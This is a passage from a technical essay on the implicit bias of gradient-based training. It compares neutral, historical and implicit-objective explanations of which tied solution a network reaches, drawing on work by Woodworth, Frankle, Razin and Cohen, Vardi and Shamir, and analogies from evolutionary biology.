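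Free fitness also helps explain near-ties in loss. If SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the weights would settle into a distribution of the same form, with probability proportional to $e^{-L/T}$ and a temperature $T$ proportional to $\eta/B$. Suppose $T$ is 0.0005 and two solutions occupy equal volumes of weight space, with losses of 0.0100 and 0.0103. The odds would favor the lower-loss solution by only 1.8 to 1, so the difference in loss would be nearly neutral. With batches ten times as large, the odds would be about 400 to 1. Real SGD noise doesn't meet these conditions, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

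### Formal links between evolution and SGD

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, compared SGD with a simple evolutionary algorithm that adds random changes to a network's parameters, measures the loss after each one separately, and keeps the best. They proved that if the number of random changes grows without limit and their size shrinks to zero, the average distance between the algorithm's step and an SGD step also shrinks to zero. This happens because, on a smooth loss surface, the point with the lowest loss within a tiny distance lies in the direction of steepest descent, and a large enough sample contains a point close to it.

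A finite sample misses that point by a random amount, and Kucharavy and colleagues use this error to connect population size with noise and suggest a new role for neutral drift. The error can be large. Their formula implies that a random direction has about a 15 percent chance of lying within 45 degrees of straight downhill for three parameters, 0.7 percent for ten, and less than 1 in $10^{16}$ for a hundred. For a network with millions of parameters, any realistic sample therefore gives a direction almost perpendicular to straight downhill, even if its best member still lowers the loss.

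The theorem also assumes that the gradient is not zero, so it does not apply to solutions with exactly zero loss. It links evolution with the descent but does not cover the choice among tied solutions. The algorithm counts a change as an improvement only if the loss falls, so at zero loss it makes no further changes, much like ordinary SGD.

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, approached the comparison from biology. In their model, each individual meets a randomly chosen environment in every generation, much as each step of SGD uses a random batch. A genotype $a$ has an average fitness $f_a$ across environments and a variance $V_a$. When selection is strong and mutations are rare, the variation acts mainly by shrinking the effective population size:

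$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \bar V/\bar f^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar V$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the population. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, 128 individuals behave like about 102. A population of specialists, whose fitness varies a lot, therefore drifts more than a population of generalists. It is easier to leave a state with strong drift than one with weak drift, so the population tends to collect among the generalists. In simulations with 128 individuals, random environments produced more generalists than evolution in the averaged environment did, and more genotypes whose mutations changed fitness little. Average fitness was lower.

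Random variation need not be neutral in its effects. If its strength varies across parameter space, it favours the regions where it is weaker, and the strength of SGD's noise does vary. Anyone who attributes the choice of solution to drift then has to explain why the noise was weaker at some solutions, which comes close to naming an implicit objective.

Ordinary training also updates one set of parameters rather than a population, so no variants compete and none reaches fixation. The analogy is closest when mutations are so rare that a whole population shares one genotype and changes as a unit. Sella and Hirsh's formula covers this case.

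### What a null model of a trained network would predict

Neutral theory predicts how often neutral changes occur and how they are distributed, but it does not explain why a species has one letter of DNA rather than another equally good one. Similarly, a neutral account of training could predict what share of a thousand runs end with each kind of solution, but it could not explain why a particular run ended with one solution rather than another.

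On the clock with 59 hours, all 29 possible spacings must be equally likely if the training data contain every sum and the starting weights for each number are independent draws from the same distribution. This is because the multiplication that turns one spacing into another also turns each correct sum into another correct sum and leaves the odds of every start unchanged. Among 290 circles from separate networks, each spacing should therefore occur about 10 times, give or take 3. If one spacing occurred 60 times, something would have broken the symmetry, such as a set of sums missing from the data.

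Most features of networks have no such symmetry, so researchers need to choose a null model. One choice is to draw random parameter settings, keep those with the same loss as the trained networks, and count how many have the feature. If selection is neutral, trained networks should have the feature as often as these random ones do. The 2021 comparison of SGD with random sampling found a strong correlation between how often the two methods produce each whole function. This null model already includes the effects of volume, so a feature can be common in it just because many settings produce it.

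*The neutral theory of molecular evolution* quotes a conjecture by Jack King and Thomas Jukes that functionally less important molecules evolve faster than more important ones. By analogy, the neutral view also predicts that the parts of a network that matter least to the loss should differ most between runs. If a part hardly affects the loss but looks the same in every run, something other than chance may be the cause.

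As with strict neutrality in biology, rejecting the null model would not show that a feature was useful. Suppose 95 percent of trained networks have a feature, but only 5 percent of random networks with the same loss do. The starting weights, uneven noise or an implicit objective could each produce that difference, but the low final loss could not, because both groups have it.

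## The view that the starting point and the route decide

On the historical view, two networks that both fit the data differ because they started from different weights or were trained on the data in a different order, much as history determined how each population of *Cerion* snails grows its white shell. Of the possible causes, the starting weights are the easiest to test, because a researcher can change them and leave everything else alone.

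The plain two-weight model supports this view only weakly. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2) and a run from (2, 0) ends at (2.6, 1.2), but the two runs begin with different predictions, so their different final predictions are unsurprising. A better test would start every run from the same function.

### The same function at different starting sizes

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model that allows this. They wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and started every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at the same size $\alpha$. The two weights can still take any values, and for any $\alpha$ they start at (0, 0), so the model at first predicts 0 for every input. The table shows where gradient flow ends on the usual training point, input (1, 2) with target 5.

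| Starting size $\alpha$ | Final weights | Prediction on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.016 |

Every row has the same data, loss, architecture, algorithm and initial function, and the final loss is always zero. Only the starting size differs, and it changes the answer on the new input from 1 to nearly 0.

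The reason is that gradient flow changes each factor at a rate proportional to the factor itself. It multiplies $u_i$ by some amount and divides $v_i$ by the same amount, and the amount depends on the input $x_i$ and on a number $m$ that adds up the error over the run:

$$u_i^2 = \alpha^2 e^{m x_i}, \qquad v_i^2 = \alpha^2 e^{-m x_i}, \qquad w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(m x_i)$$

The number $m$ is the same for both weights, and training stops when $m$ is large enough for the model to fit. If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny $m$ is enough. Since sinh is almost linear near zero, the weights grow in proportion to the inputs and end at (1, 2). If $\alpha$ is small, $m$ has to be large, and sinh is then close to exponential, so the second weight, whose input is twice as big, becomes much larger than the first.

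These final weights also minimize a quantity. Solving the last equation for $m x_i$ gives $\text{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$, and a function with these slopes is lowest, among the weights that fit, exactly where training ends:

$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

Woodworth and colleagues proved this for any number of weights and examples, provided that training reaches zero loss. For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows roughly like $|z|\log|z|$, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero the result approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is (0, 2.5). Knowing the data, the loss, the architecture and the algorithm is not enough to write down $Q_\alpha$, because it also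 depends on how the run began.

The relative sizes of the starting values can matter too. Suppose the factors of the first weight start twice as large as the others. When the starting values are large, the model now ends at (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). When they are very small, it still ends near (0, 2.5), so their relative sizes have no noticeable effect on the result.

### Lazy training and feature learning

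At $\alpha = 10$, the factors $u_2$ and $v_2$ move only half a percent, from 10 to about 10.05 and 9.95. At $\alpha = 0.01$, $u_2$ grows to about 1.58, 158 times its starting value.

The first case is in the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime. The parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. The second case is feature learning, which Woodworth and colleagues call the rich regime. Here training reshapes the network's features. Chizat and colleagues had already shown that, under some technical conditions, a large enough starting scale makes a homogeneous model lazy, however many parameters it has. A wide network can also be lazy even if its output starts near zero, because many small products add up.

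The difference can determine whether a model generalizes. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the answer. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs on the order of $5 \log 1{,}000$, or about 35, examples, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of 1,000. But training from a tiny start is slow, because the loss is flat where all the factors are zero. In experiments with deep ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard starting sizes lie at the edge of the lazy regime.

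How small the start must be depends on depth. Woodworth and colleagues could guarantee a result near the sparse solution only for exponentially small $\alpha$. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) derives the exact rate and proves the first lower bounds. In the model with squares, the distance from the sparse solution shrinks like $\alpha^{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. In the two-weight example $\rho$ is 1/2, so the distance shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, as the last two rows of the table show. If each weight is a difference of cubes, the distance shrinks like $\alpha^3$, and even a start at 0.1 gives about (0.006, 2.50).

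In simulations with noisy data, Matt and Stöger found $\rho$ very close to 1. The model with squares then approaches the sparse solution extremely slowly as the starting size shrinks, so its answer still depends on the starting size for any realistic value. They also cite results showing that label noise, and large steps combined with SGD, act like a smaller starting size in this model.

### Transformers that compose or memorize

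Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, looked for the same effect in transformers. Each input contained a number followed by two symbols, each meaning "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" or "subtract 8", and the network had to apply both. Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 had correct training answers. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", they deliberately gave a wrong answer, the number minus 6 instead of minus 10. The reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", never appeared in training.

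Two rules fit these data. A network can learn what each symbol does, store the one exception, and answer 40 when it sees 50 with the missing pair. Or it can treat the order of the symbols as irrelevant and answer 44, copying the exception. Networks that started with small weights mostly answered 40, and those that started with larger weights mostly answered 44. Deeper networks that started with still larger weights did badly even on pairs they had seen.

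In networks that learned the separate symbols, the first layer combined the number with each symbol individually. In the others, it merged the two symbols, so a pair and its reverse had nearly the same internal representation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a network with a small start has to build up its capacity during training, so four simple operations are easier for it to learn than ten unordered pairs.

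They reported the best result from nine learning rates for each setting, so the results are better evidence of what a starting size allows than of what it usually produces. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, followed the same trend. On other language and reasoning tests, they changed the weight decay together with the starting size, so those results can't separate the effects of the two. One of these tests, COGS, still illustrates the general problem, because both settings passed 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones.

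Later work weakened the claim that the starting size decides by itself. A January 2025 follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, credits small starts and strong weight decay together. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers on a related task with eight symbols, each standing for a random reshuffling of 16 items, and held out 19 of the 64 pairs. Without weight decay, accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 at every starting size. With weight decay, smaller starts were not always better. Slightly above the usual starting size, all 12 runs scored at least 0.84, but at half the usual size, only 8 of 12 scored above 0.5. Ali attributes this to training from a small start running out of time.

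Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, tested the idea on language models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters. Smaller starting weights and ten times the weight decay raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 4.6 and 3.4 points respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model improved from 21.8 to 40.2. These gains are weaker evidence for the historical view than they look. Very small starting weights made the larger model's training unstable, so Hang and colleagues made them only slightly smaller than usual, and most of the change in that model was in the weight decay. In their smaller-scale tests, the same kind of change also lowered the test loss, so the networks being compared were not equally good.

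### When a run commits itself

Two runs that start from the same weights can also reach different solutions, because SGD draws its batches at random. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found a way to tell when in training this randomness stops affecting which region of solutions a run reaches. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies with the examples in different orders and with different random alterations to the images. Then they measured the error of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results, such as their average. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line, they counted the two results as lying in one connected region.

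When the two copies were made at the very start of training, error stayed low along the line between the trained copies only for a small network that classified handwritten digits. For the other networks, it rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had begun with identical weights. When the copies were made later in training, error stayed low for these networks too.

| Network | Training images | Copies end in one region from | Share of training |
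|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18th pass through the data | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28th pass through the data | 16% |

These figures use test error. By training error, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle within the range Frankle and colleagues tried. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, they also checked that copies made later did not pass merely because they had less time left to separate.

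Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, and the only difference was one small disturbance to the weights. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions, but soon afterwards the same change had no such effect. Wider networks, shallower networks and networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the beginning were more stable. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, although extra pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

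*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one explanation for why the early choice lasts. The study repeated the copying experiment and measured curvature as well as loss along the line. It argues that a sharply curved stretch can confine a run even if the loss there is low, because noise tends to push training toward flatter places. These curvature barriers became relatively more important late in training.

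But networks in different regions may still behave the same, because they may differ only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues cite work in which reordering the neurons brought independently trained networks into one connected region. So these experiments show when training settles on a region of weight space, but not whether the choice of region affects the network's behaviour.

### Critical periods

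If an untreated cataract clouds a child's eye in the first years of life, the child may never see well with that eye, even after surgery. Ali reviews earlier evidence for similar critical periods in neural networks. Achille and colleagues (2018) found that a temporary deficit early in training did permanent damage. Golatkar and colleagues (2019) found that weight decay and data augmentation matter much more early in training than near its end. Kleinman and colleagues (2024) found critical periods even in deep linear networks.

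Ali applied weight decay during only part of a 20,000-step run. A single 5,000-step window in the middle worked about as well as weight decay throughout, with accuracies on the held-out pairs of 0.74 to 0.93, compared with 0.91. Weight decay in only the first or last 5,000 steps gave 0.15, which Ali treats as chance. The total amount of weight decay was the same in every window, so the timing made the difference. Moving the first window 100 steps later raised the average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61, and moving it 400 steps later raised it to 0.93.

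Each of those averages covers three runs, and the preprint has a single author and uses very small networks. Ali also reports that constant weight decay worked better than any window when networks learned modular arithmetic, and that no schedule produced a network that could combine commands in new ways on SCAN, a test of that ability. But on the task behind those averages, the timing of weight decay decided which rule a network learned, and its final loss did not show whether the decay came in the first quarter of training or the second.

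### Asking how a feature arose

If the timing of an influence can matter this much, a researcher who examines only the finished network may miss the cause of what it contains. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra (2023) argues that many interpretability researchers make this mistake. Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was proud to host it, because without knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved, they had trouble recognizing the bird as a victim. Saphra thinks interpretations of a trained network can be just as appealing and just as wrong, since a feature may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a side effect of something else.

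In her main example, she and her colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins of the loss, but one cluster might instead have been a stage that slower runs had not yet left. The finished networks alone could not settle the question, but they also looked at networks saved during training. Those at the centre of a cluster became more tightly connected to it over time, which supports the idea of a trap, although some others moved to the better cluster.

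Saphra therefore asks researchers to repeat any analysis of a finished network on several checkpoints saved during its training, and points to families of language models with publicly released checkpoints. She doesn't claim that this is always necessary or sufficient, since researchers can see what some parts of a network do without knowing their history, and causal claims need experiments that intervene.

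Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, turn this advice into a research programme in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). They object that developers treat a trained model as a fixed object and patch its faults, when they should ask why the faults developed. They propose three tests of whether the field understands training: predicting a model's properties before the run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. They think researchers can currently predict the loss well from a model's size and computing budget, but can predict little else.

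The best example for this view is selective neurons, which respond to only one class of image. Like the neuron for dogs' ears, they seemed easy to explain by their usefulness. Later research found that they harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training. In another case, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. By changing when the representation appeared, they confirmed that it caused the improvement.

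These examples vary in how much they support the claim that the route decides between tied solutions. The syntax experiment shows that one step of training depends on another, which could be true even if every run ended in the same place. The clusters of text classifiers are more relevant because those runs ended in different places.

### A dependence that may be small, temporary or erratic

The starting point and route often have little effect on ordinary test accuracy, so a critic can accept all of these results and still doubt that history explains much. The ResNet-20 networks that Frankle and colleagues trained from three different starts scored 91.7 ± 0.1 percent, even though copies from a single start could end up so far apart that networks with weights between theirs guessed at random. But ordinary test accuracy can miss the effect of history, because the COGS networks also had similar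 test accuracy and then failed differently on new kinds of sentence.

Weight decay can also make the effect of a run's history fade. In one run, the plain two-weight model starts at (2, 0) and trains with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay that shrinks both weights by 0.1 percent at every step. After 100 steps the weights are about (2.45, 1.27), still close to where the start would lead without weight decay. After 5,000 steps they are about (1.01, 1.99), almost exactly where a run from (0, 0) ends up. Hang and colleagues found something similar in language models with 180 million parameters. With weak weight decay, the size of the final weights still reflected their starting size, but with strong weight decay, runs from very different starts ended with weights of comparable size. In Ali's experiments, however, weight decay at the wrong time did not erase the effect of the run's earlier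 history.

The harder objection is that the outcome may depend on the starting point and the route without following any pattern. If changing one weight early in training sends a network to a different region, then "this weight was slightly larger" is a true explanation of where the run ended, and it meets Lipton's demand for a difference between the two histories. But it gives no information about the next run, which will have different weights and be sensitive to changes at different moments.

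This counts against explaining a network by its random seed, but much less against explaining it by its starting size. Woodworth and colleagues' formula holds for any data that the model can fit, so a developer can choose the starting size $\alpha$ and predict the result. Ali's small starts fall between these two cases. In those runs, 8 of 12 learned to combine the symbols, and the starting size explains why the odds were 8 in 12 rather than 12 in 12, but not which runs succeeded.

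Some critics think training is too random for theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that physicists and geneticists handle random processes with statistics. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't obviously help the historical view. The statistical theory of a gas can predict its pressure without following any particle because the particles' individual routes don't affect it.

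## Whether every training preference can be written as an objective

In Woodworth and colleagues' model, the size of the starting weights determines where training ends, as the historical view holds, and the final weights minimize a function, $Q_\alpha$, as the implicit-objective view holds. The two views would hardly disagree if every case worked this way, but several theorems show that some do not. What these theorems rule out depends on which functions one allows as objectives.

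### A function for any outcome

Every training preference can trivially be written as an objective if any function is allowed. If a run of the two-weight model ends at (3, 1), the function $(w_1-3)^2+(w_2-1)^2$ is lowest there, and a similar function exists for any other solution. A single function can also cover all runs. It equals 0 if the weights are the ones that training reaches on the given data, and 1 otherwise. Vardi and Shamir (2020) mention this construction in a footnote to *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*. It can't be used to predict the solution, because calculating its values requires running the training first.

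A constant function is trivial in the opposite way. Every solution minimizes it, including whichever one training selects.

The claim that training minimizes some function therefore has content only if the function is restricted. We can require that it be chosen before seeing the data, be the same for every starting point, or be of a named kind, such as a norm. We can also require that it have a single lowest point among the solutions, so that it selects one of them. In linear models, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point. Distance from the starting point does not depend on the inputs or targets and always selects a single solution, but it is a different function for each starting point.

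### A matrix that defeats every norm

Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix and have to fill in the fourth:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any value of the unknown entry $x$ fits the data. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen trained a product of two or more matrices to match the known entries. They analysed gradient flow starting from factors that were balanced in size.

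The proof rests on the determinant, $w_{11}w_{22} - w_{12}w_{21}$, which never changes sign under this kind of training. If it starts positive, then at every later moment

$$w_{11}w_{22} > w_{12}w_{21}$$

As the loss falls, the right side approaches 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, so $w_{11}$ must grow without limit. For example, once the known entries are all within 0.01 of their targets, $w_{11}$ is larger than $0.99^2/0.01$, or about 98. Every norm of a matrix grows without limit when one entry does, so this one problem rules out all norms, while the four-by-four matrix that refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture ruled out only that norm.

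Meanwhile the matrix gets closer and closer to rank 1. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank, a continuous version of rank that is 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

| Free entry $x$ | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

With the usual random starts, the determinant is positive half the time, because reversing the signs in one row gives an equally likely matrix whose determinant has the opposite sign. The theorem does not cover the other half. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero applies only to two factors whose starting product is a multiple of the identity matrix. In their other experiments, the free entry grew as the loss fell, much more with three or more factors than with two, until the runs left the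 predicted curve.

The effect doesn't require the corner entry to be exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, the same inequality means $x$ must be at least 100, although $x = 0$ would fit the known entries equally well and give a nuclear norm of about 2.

### One neuron without an objective

Vardi and Shamir ruled out a much wider class of objectives than norms, using a model that always ends at finite weights. The model is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs ReLU($w \cdot x$), trained on squared error by gradient flow from zero. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, training ends at the solution nearest the start, as in a linear model. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, which changes where training ends.

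Their example has three inputs: (3, −1, 0) with target 16, (4, 2, 0) with target 18, and (0, $\gamma$, $\gamma$) with target 0. For any $\gamma$, the weights (5, −1, $s$) fit all three whenever $s$ is zero or negative. But $\gamma$ affects which of these values of $s$ training reaches.

| $\gamma$ | Final $s$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

Early in training, the neuron gives a positive output for the third input, so the slope pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight turns negative, the output for that input drops to zero, and the third weight stops moving. A larger $\gamma$ makes the early push stronger.

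Suppose that training always ends at a solution where some function $R$ of the weights is lowest. The weights with $s = 0$ and with $s = -0.04$ fit the data both when $\gamma$ is 0 and when it is 1. Training ends at one of them in the first problem and at the other in the second, so $R$ must be equal at both. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and scaling the targets scales it, so $R$ must have many more ties of the same kind. By linking these ties, Vardi and Shamir prove that $R$ has the same value at every set of weights except possibly zero, so it can't favor one nonzero solution over another. Letting $R$ depend on the starting weights wouldn't help, because every run in the proof starts from zero.

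They argue that a similar result holds for a neuron with a trainable outgoing weight. In that case, a function of the parameters can express only a preference for incoming and outgoing weights that end up equally large. This result relies on an assumption that they checked by simulation but did not prove.

The theorem concerns exact descriptions, and the sum of squares is still roughly right. With $\gamma = 5$, the final weights are less than 0.1 percent longer than the shortest solution. Vardi and Shamir prove that they can never be more than twice as long. During training, the distance from such a neuron's weights to any solution never increases. The final weights are therefore no further from the shortest solution than zero is, and that distance is the shortest solution's length. By the triangle inequality, the final weights are at most twice that long.

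### The same start with different data

Functions that depend on the start, as $Q_\alpha$ does, can't always describe nonlinear networks exactly. *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a second small model, a neuron that outputs $a/(1+e^{-wx})$. The neuron trains on a single example, always from $w = 0.922$ and $a = 2.868$.

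| Training example | Final weights | Output for the new input −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, target 1 | $w \approx 0.08$, $a \approx 1.92$ | 0.92 |
| Input 12.307, target 1.400 | $w \approx 0.92$, $a \approx 1.40$ | 0.40 |

Both pairs of weights fit both examples. With the large input, the neuron is on the flat part of its curve, so training changes almost only $a$. With the small input, training lowers both weights. A function of the weights and their starting values would have to be equally low at both endpoints, so it cannot predict which one a run will reach. Unlike in the ReLU example, the two solutions here give very different outputs on a new input.

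Zhang, Xu and colleagues turn this into a method for building arbitrarily smooth activation functions that force such ties at infinitely many points. They believe the same thing happens throughout the training of ordinary networks, but their proofs mostly concern networks with one hidden neuron.

### Convex problems

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) shows the same failure without a neural network, using convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. One of these losses is lowest at every point ($\alpha$, 1) with $\alpha \ge 0$, and near the origin its slope pushes the weights to the right as well as up. Gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at about (0.19, 1), although (0, 1) is nearer. If the loss is instead the squared distance to the line through the minimizers, gradient flow from the same start ends at (0, 1).

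Both endpoints minimize both losses, so a fixed function that accounts for both runs must have the same value at each endpoint. But the sum of squares, like any function that curves upward everywhere, would then be lower somewhere between them, and neither run ended there. By adjusting and rotating the first loss, Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to every function that is not constant away from zero. They add a mild condition to exclude functions that penalize only scattered points that training would never reach.

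They also let the function depend on the source of the examples, though not on the particular examples drawn from it. They built a problem in which each example pushes some of the weights in one of two directions, chosen at random, and both directions lead to the same loss. SGD's final weights therefore depend on a long series of random choices. For any such function, a huge set of solutions matches SGD's on both the loss and the function's value. The set is so large that choosing freely from it could mean badly overfitting other convex problems.

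A standard theorem shows that models trained with SGD still predict new data well on convex problems, so here the implicit objective can't explain the good predictions without further facts about the problem. Dauber and colleagues chose these problems to make the point, and their result requires the number of weights to grow as fast as the number of examples. They think some implicit bias always exists, so finding one may explain little.

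### Rank and other replies

Razin and Cohen suggest replacing norms with rank. When the corner entry is 0.01, the matrix has rank 1 only at $x = 100$, the edge of the region that training can reach from a positive determinant. When the corner entry is 0, every solution has rank 2, so rank doesn't distinguish between them. Effective rank does, but it has no minimum, because increasing $x$ always lowers it. We can then say that training keeps lowering the effective rank, but not that it finds the minimum.

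Razin and Cohen tested the idea on tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions, and found that gradient descent from small starting values again tended toward low rank. Factorizing a tensor corresponds to training a certain nonlinear network, so they hypothesized in 2020 that a notion of rank for modern networks, which would first have to be defined, might explain why those networks generalize. Rank is also compatible with Vardi and Shamir's theorem about a single neuron, but only because the theorem allows a constant function. A neuron's weights form a matrix with one row, whose rank is 1 unless all the weights are zero, so rank cannot explain which nonzero weights training selects.

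Vardi and Shamir also suggest either accepting an approximate objective, such as the sum of squares with its factor of two, or letting the objective depend on the data in some simple way. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, illustrates the second option. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. After 10 steps the weight is 0.65, which is also the value that minimizes the same loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.54)w^2$. After 50 steps, the matching penalty has a coefficient of 0.005 instead of 0.54. For a linear model with many weights, Alnur Ali and colleagues derived the exact penalty, which depends on the training inputs, the learning rate and the number of steps.

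### Estimating the objective of a trained network

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure implicit objectives instead of deriving them. They assume that the final weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the loss. A researcher can therefore compute the slope of the loss and search a proposed family of penalties for the one that best cancels it.

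In the two-weight model with an explicit penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, for example, training ends at about (0.83, 1.67), where the slope of the loss alone is about (−0.83, −1.67). A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ has slope $\lambda$(0.83, 1.67) there, so the two slopes cancel only if $\lambda = 1$, which matches the penalty used in training.

The method did well where the answer was known in advance. It recovered the strengths of explicit penalties on deep ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. Rudoler and colleagues also recovered Ali's penalty for early stopping in a regression with ten weights by combining the results of ten training runs on different data. From a single run, they could fit only a simpler penalty that differed from the theoretical one. Training with this simpler penalty and without early stopping still produced the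 same weights as the original run.

The next case, dropout in networks that classify handwritten digits, had no known answer. In linear models, dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In these networks, the best squared-weight penalty accounted for only a small part of the slope, and training with it in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. This penalty therefore does not adequately describe dropout, though some other penalty might do better.

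The method also has trouble with tied solutions. When gradient descent takes the two-weight model from zero to (1, 2) without a penalty, the slope of the loss at (1, 2) is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero as well. Comparing each step with the slope doesn't help, because plain gradient descent follows the slope exactly. The method detects departures from pure loss reduction, but training can prefer one tied solution to another without departing from it.

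### What biologists mean by maximizing fitness

Biologists have long disagreed about whether natural selection maximizes fitness. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, separates four versions of the claim. It can be about where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves, and about a population's average fitness or whether individuals behave in the way that is best for their own fitness. Birch argues that none of the four implies any of the others. For instance, a population's average fitness might rise reliably but stop short of its maximum.

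Training changes one network at a time, so the contrast between averages and individuals has no close counterpart. The contrast between stopping and moving does matter, because an implicit objective can correctly describe where training stops but not the direction in which it moves, or the reverse. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0, 0) stops at the solution with the smallest norm, but the norm rises from 0 to 2.24 along the way. In the model that predicts $abx$, finite steps shrink the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$, but the run with a step size of 0.2 stops at (2.02, 0.50), far from the balanced solution (1, 1).

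Population genetics has counterexamples to both claims about average fitness. In 1964 Moran described a model with two genes in which selection alone makes average fitness fall. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring. R. A. Fisher's theorem, often cited to defend the claim that selection raises average fitness, concerns only what would happen if each gene variant's effect stayed the same. Selection changes those effects as it makes variants more or less common. The penalty for early stopping also changes during training, so the weight minimizes a different objective after 10 steps than after 50.

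Some defenders of the principle redefine where evolution stops. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause severe illness, so selection can hold the gene at a steady frequency while many people lack the protection. This looks like a stopping point at which not everyone has the best trait. Alan Grafen's definition excludes it because selection still favours people with one copy. But the definition accepts a population in which everyone has exactly one copy, even though selection will start to change that population as soon as children with two copies or none are born. Grafen conceded that this seems to involve some evasion. Defining an objective that is 0 wherever training ends takes this kind of repair to its extreme.

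Birch concludes that biologists can do without a general principle if they use models of optimal traits to suggest hypotheses and don't treat the models' results as knowledge until they have checked the genetics.

### Explanation or redescription

The same standard applies to the claim that training behaves as if it minimized some function. For early stopping, the penalty of 0.54 gives exactly the right weight, 0.65. But the learning rate and the number of steps determine the penalty, and they also caused the weight to be 0.65, so for that one run the penalty redescribes the result.

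An objective is more useful when someone can write it down before training and apply it to new cases. The smallest norm is such an objective for linear models that start from zero. But correct predictions do not establish that training responds to the norm, since the wrong penalty for early stopping also reproduced the right weights. Training does not move a two-weight model placed at (5, 0).

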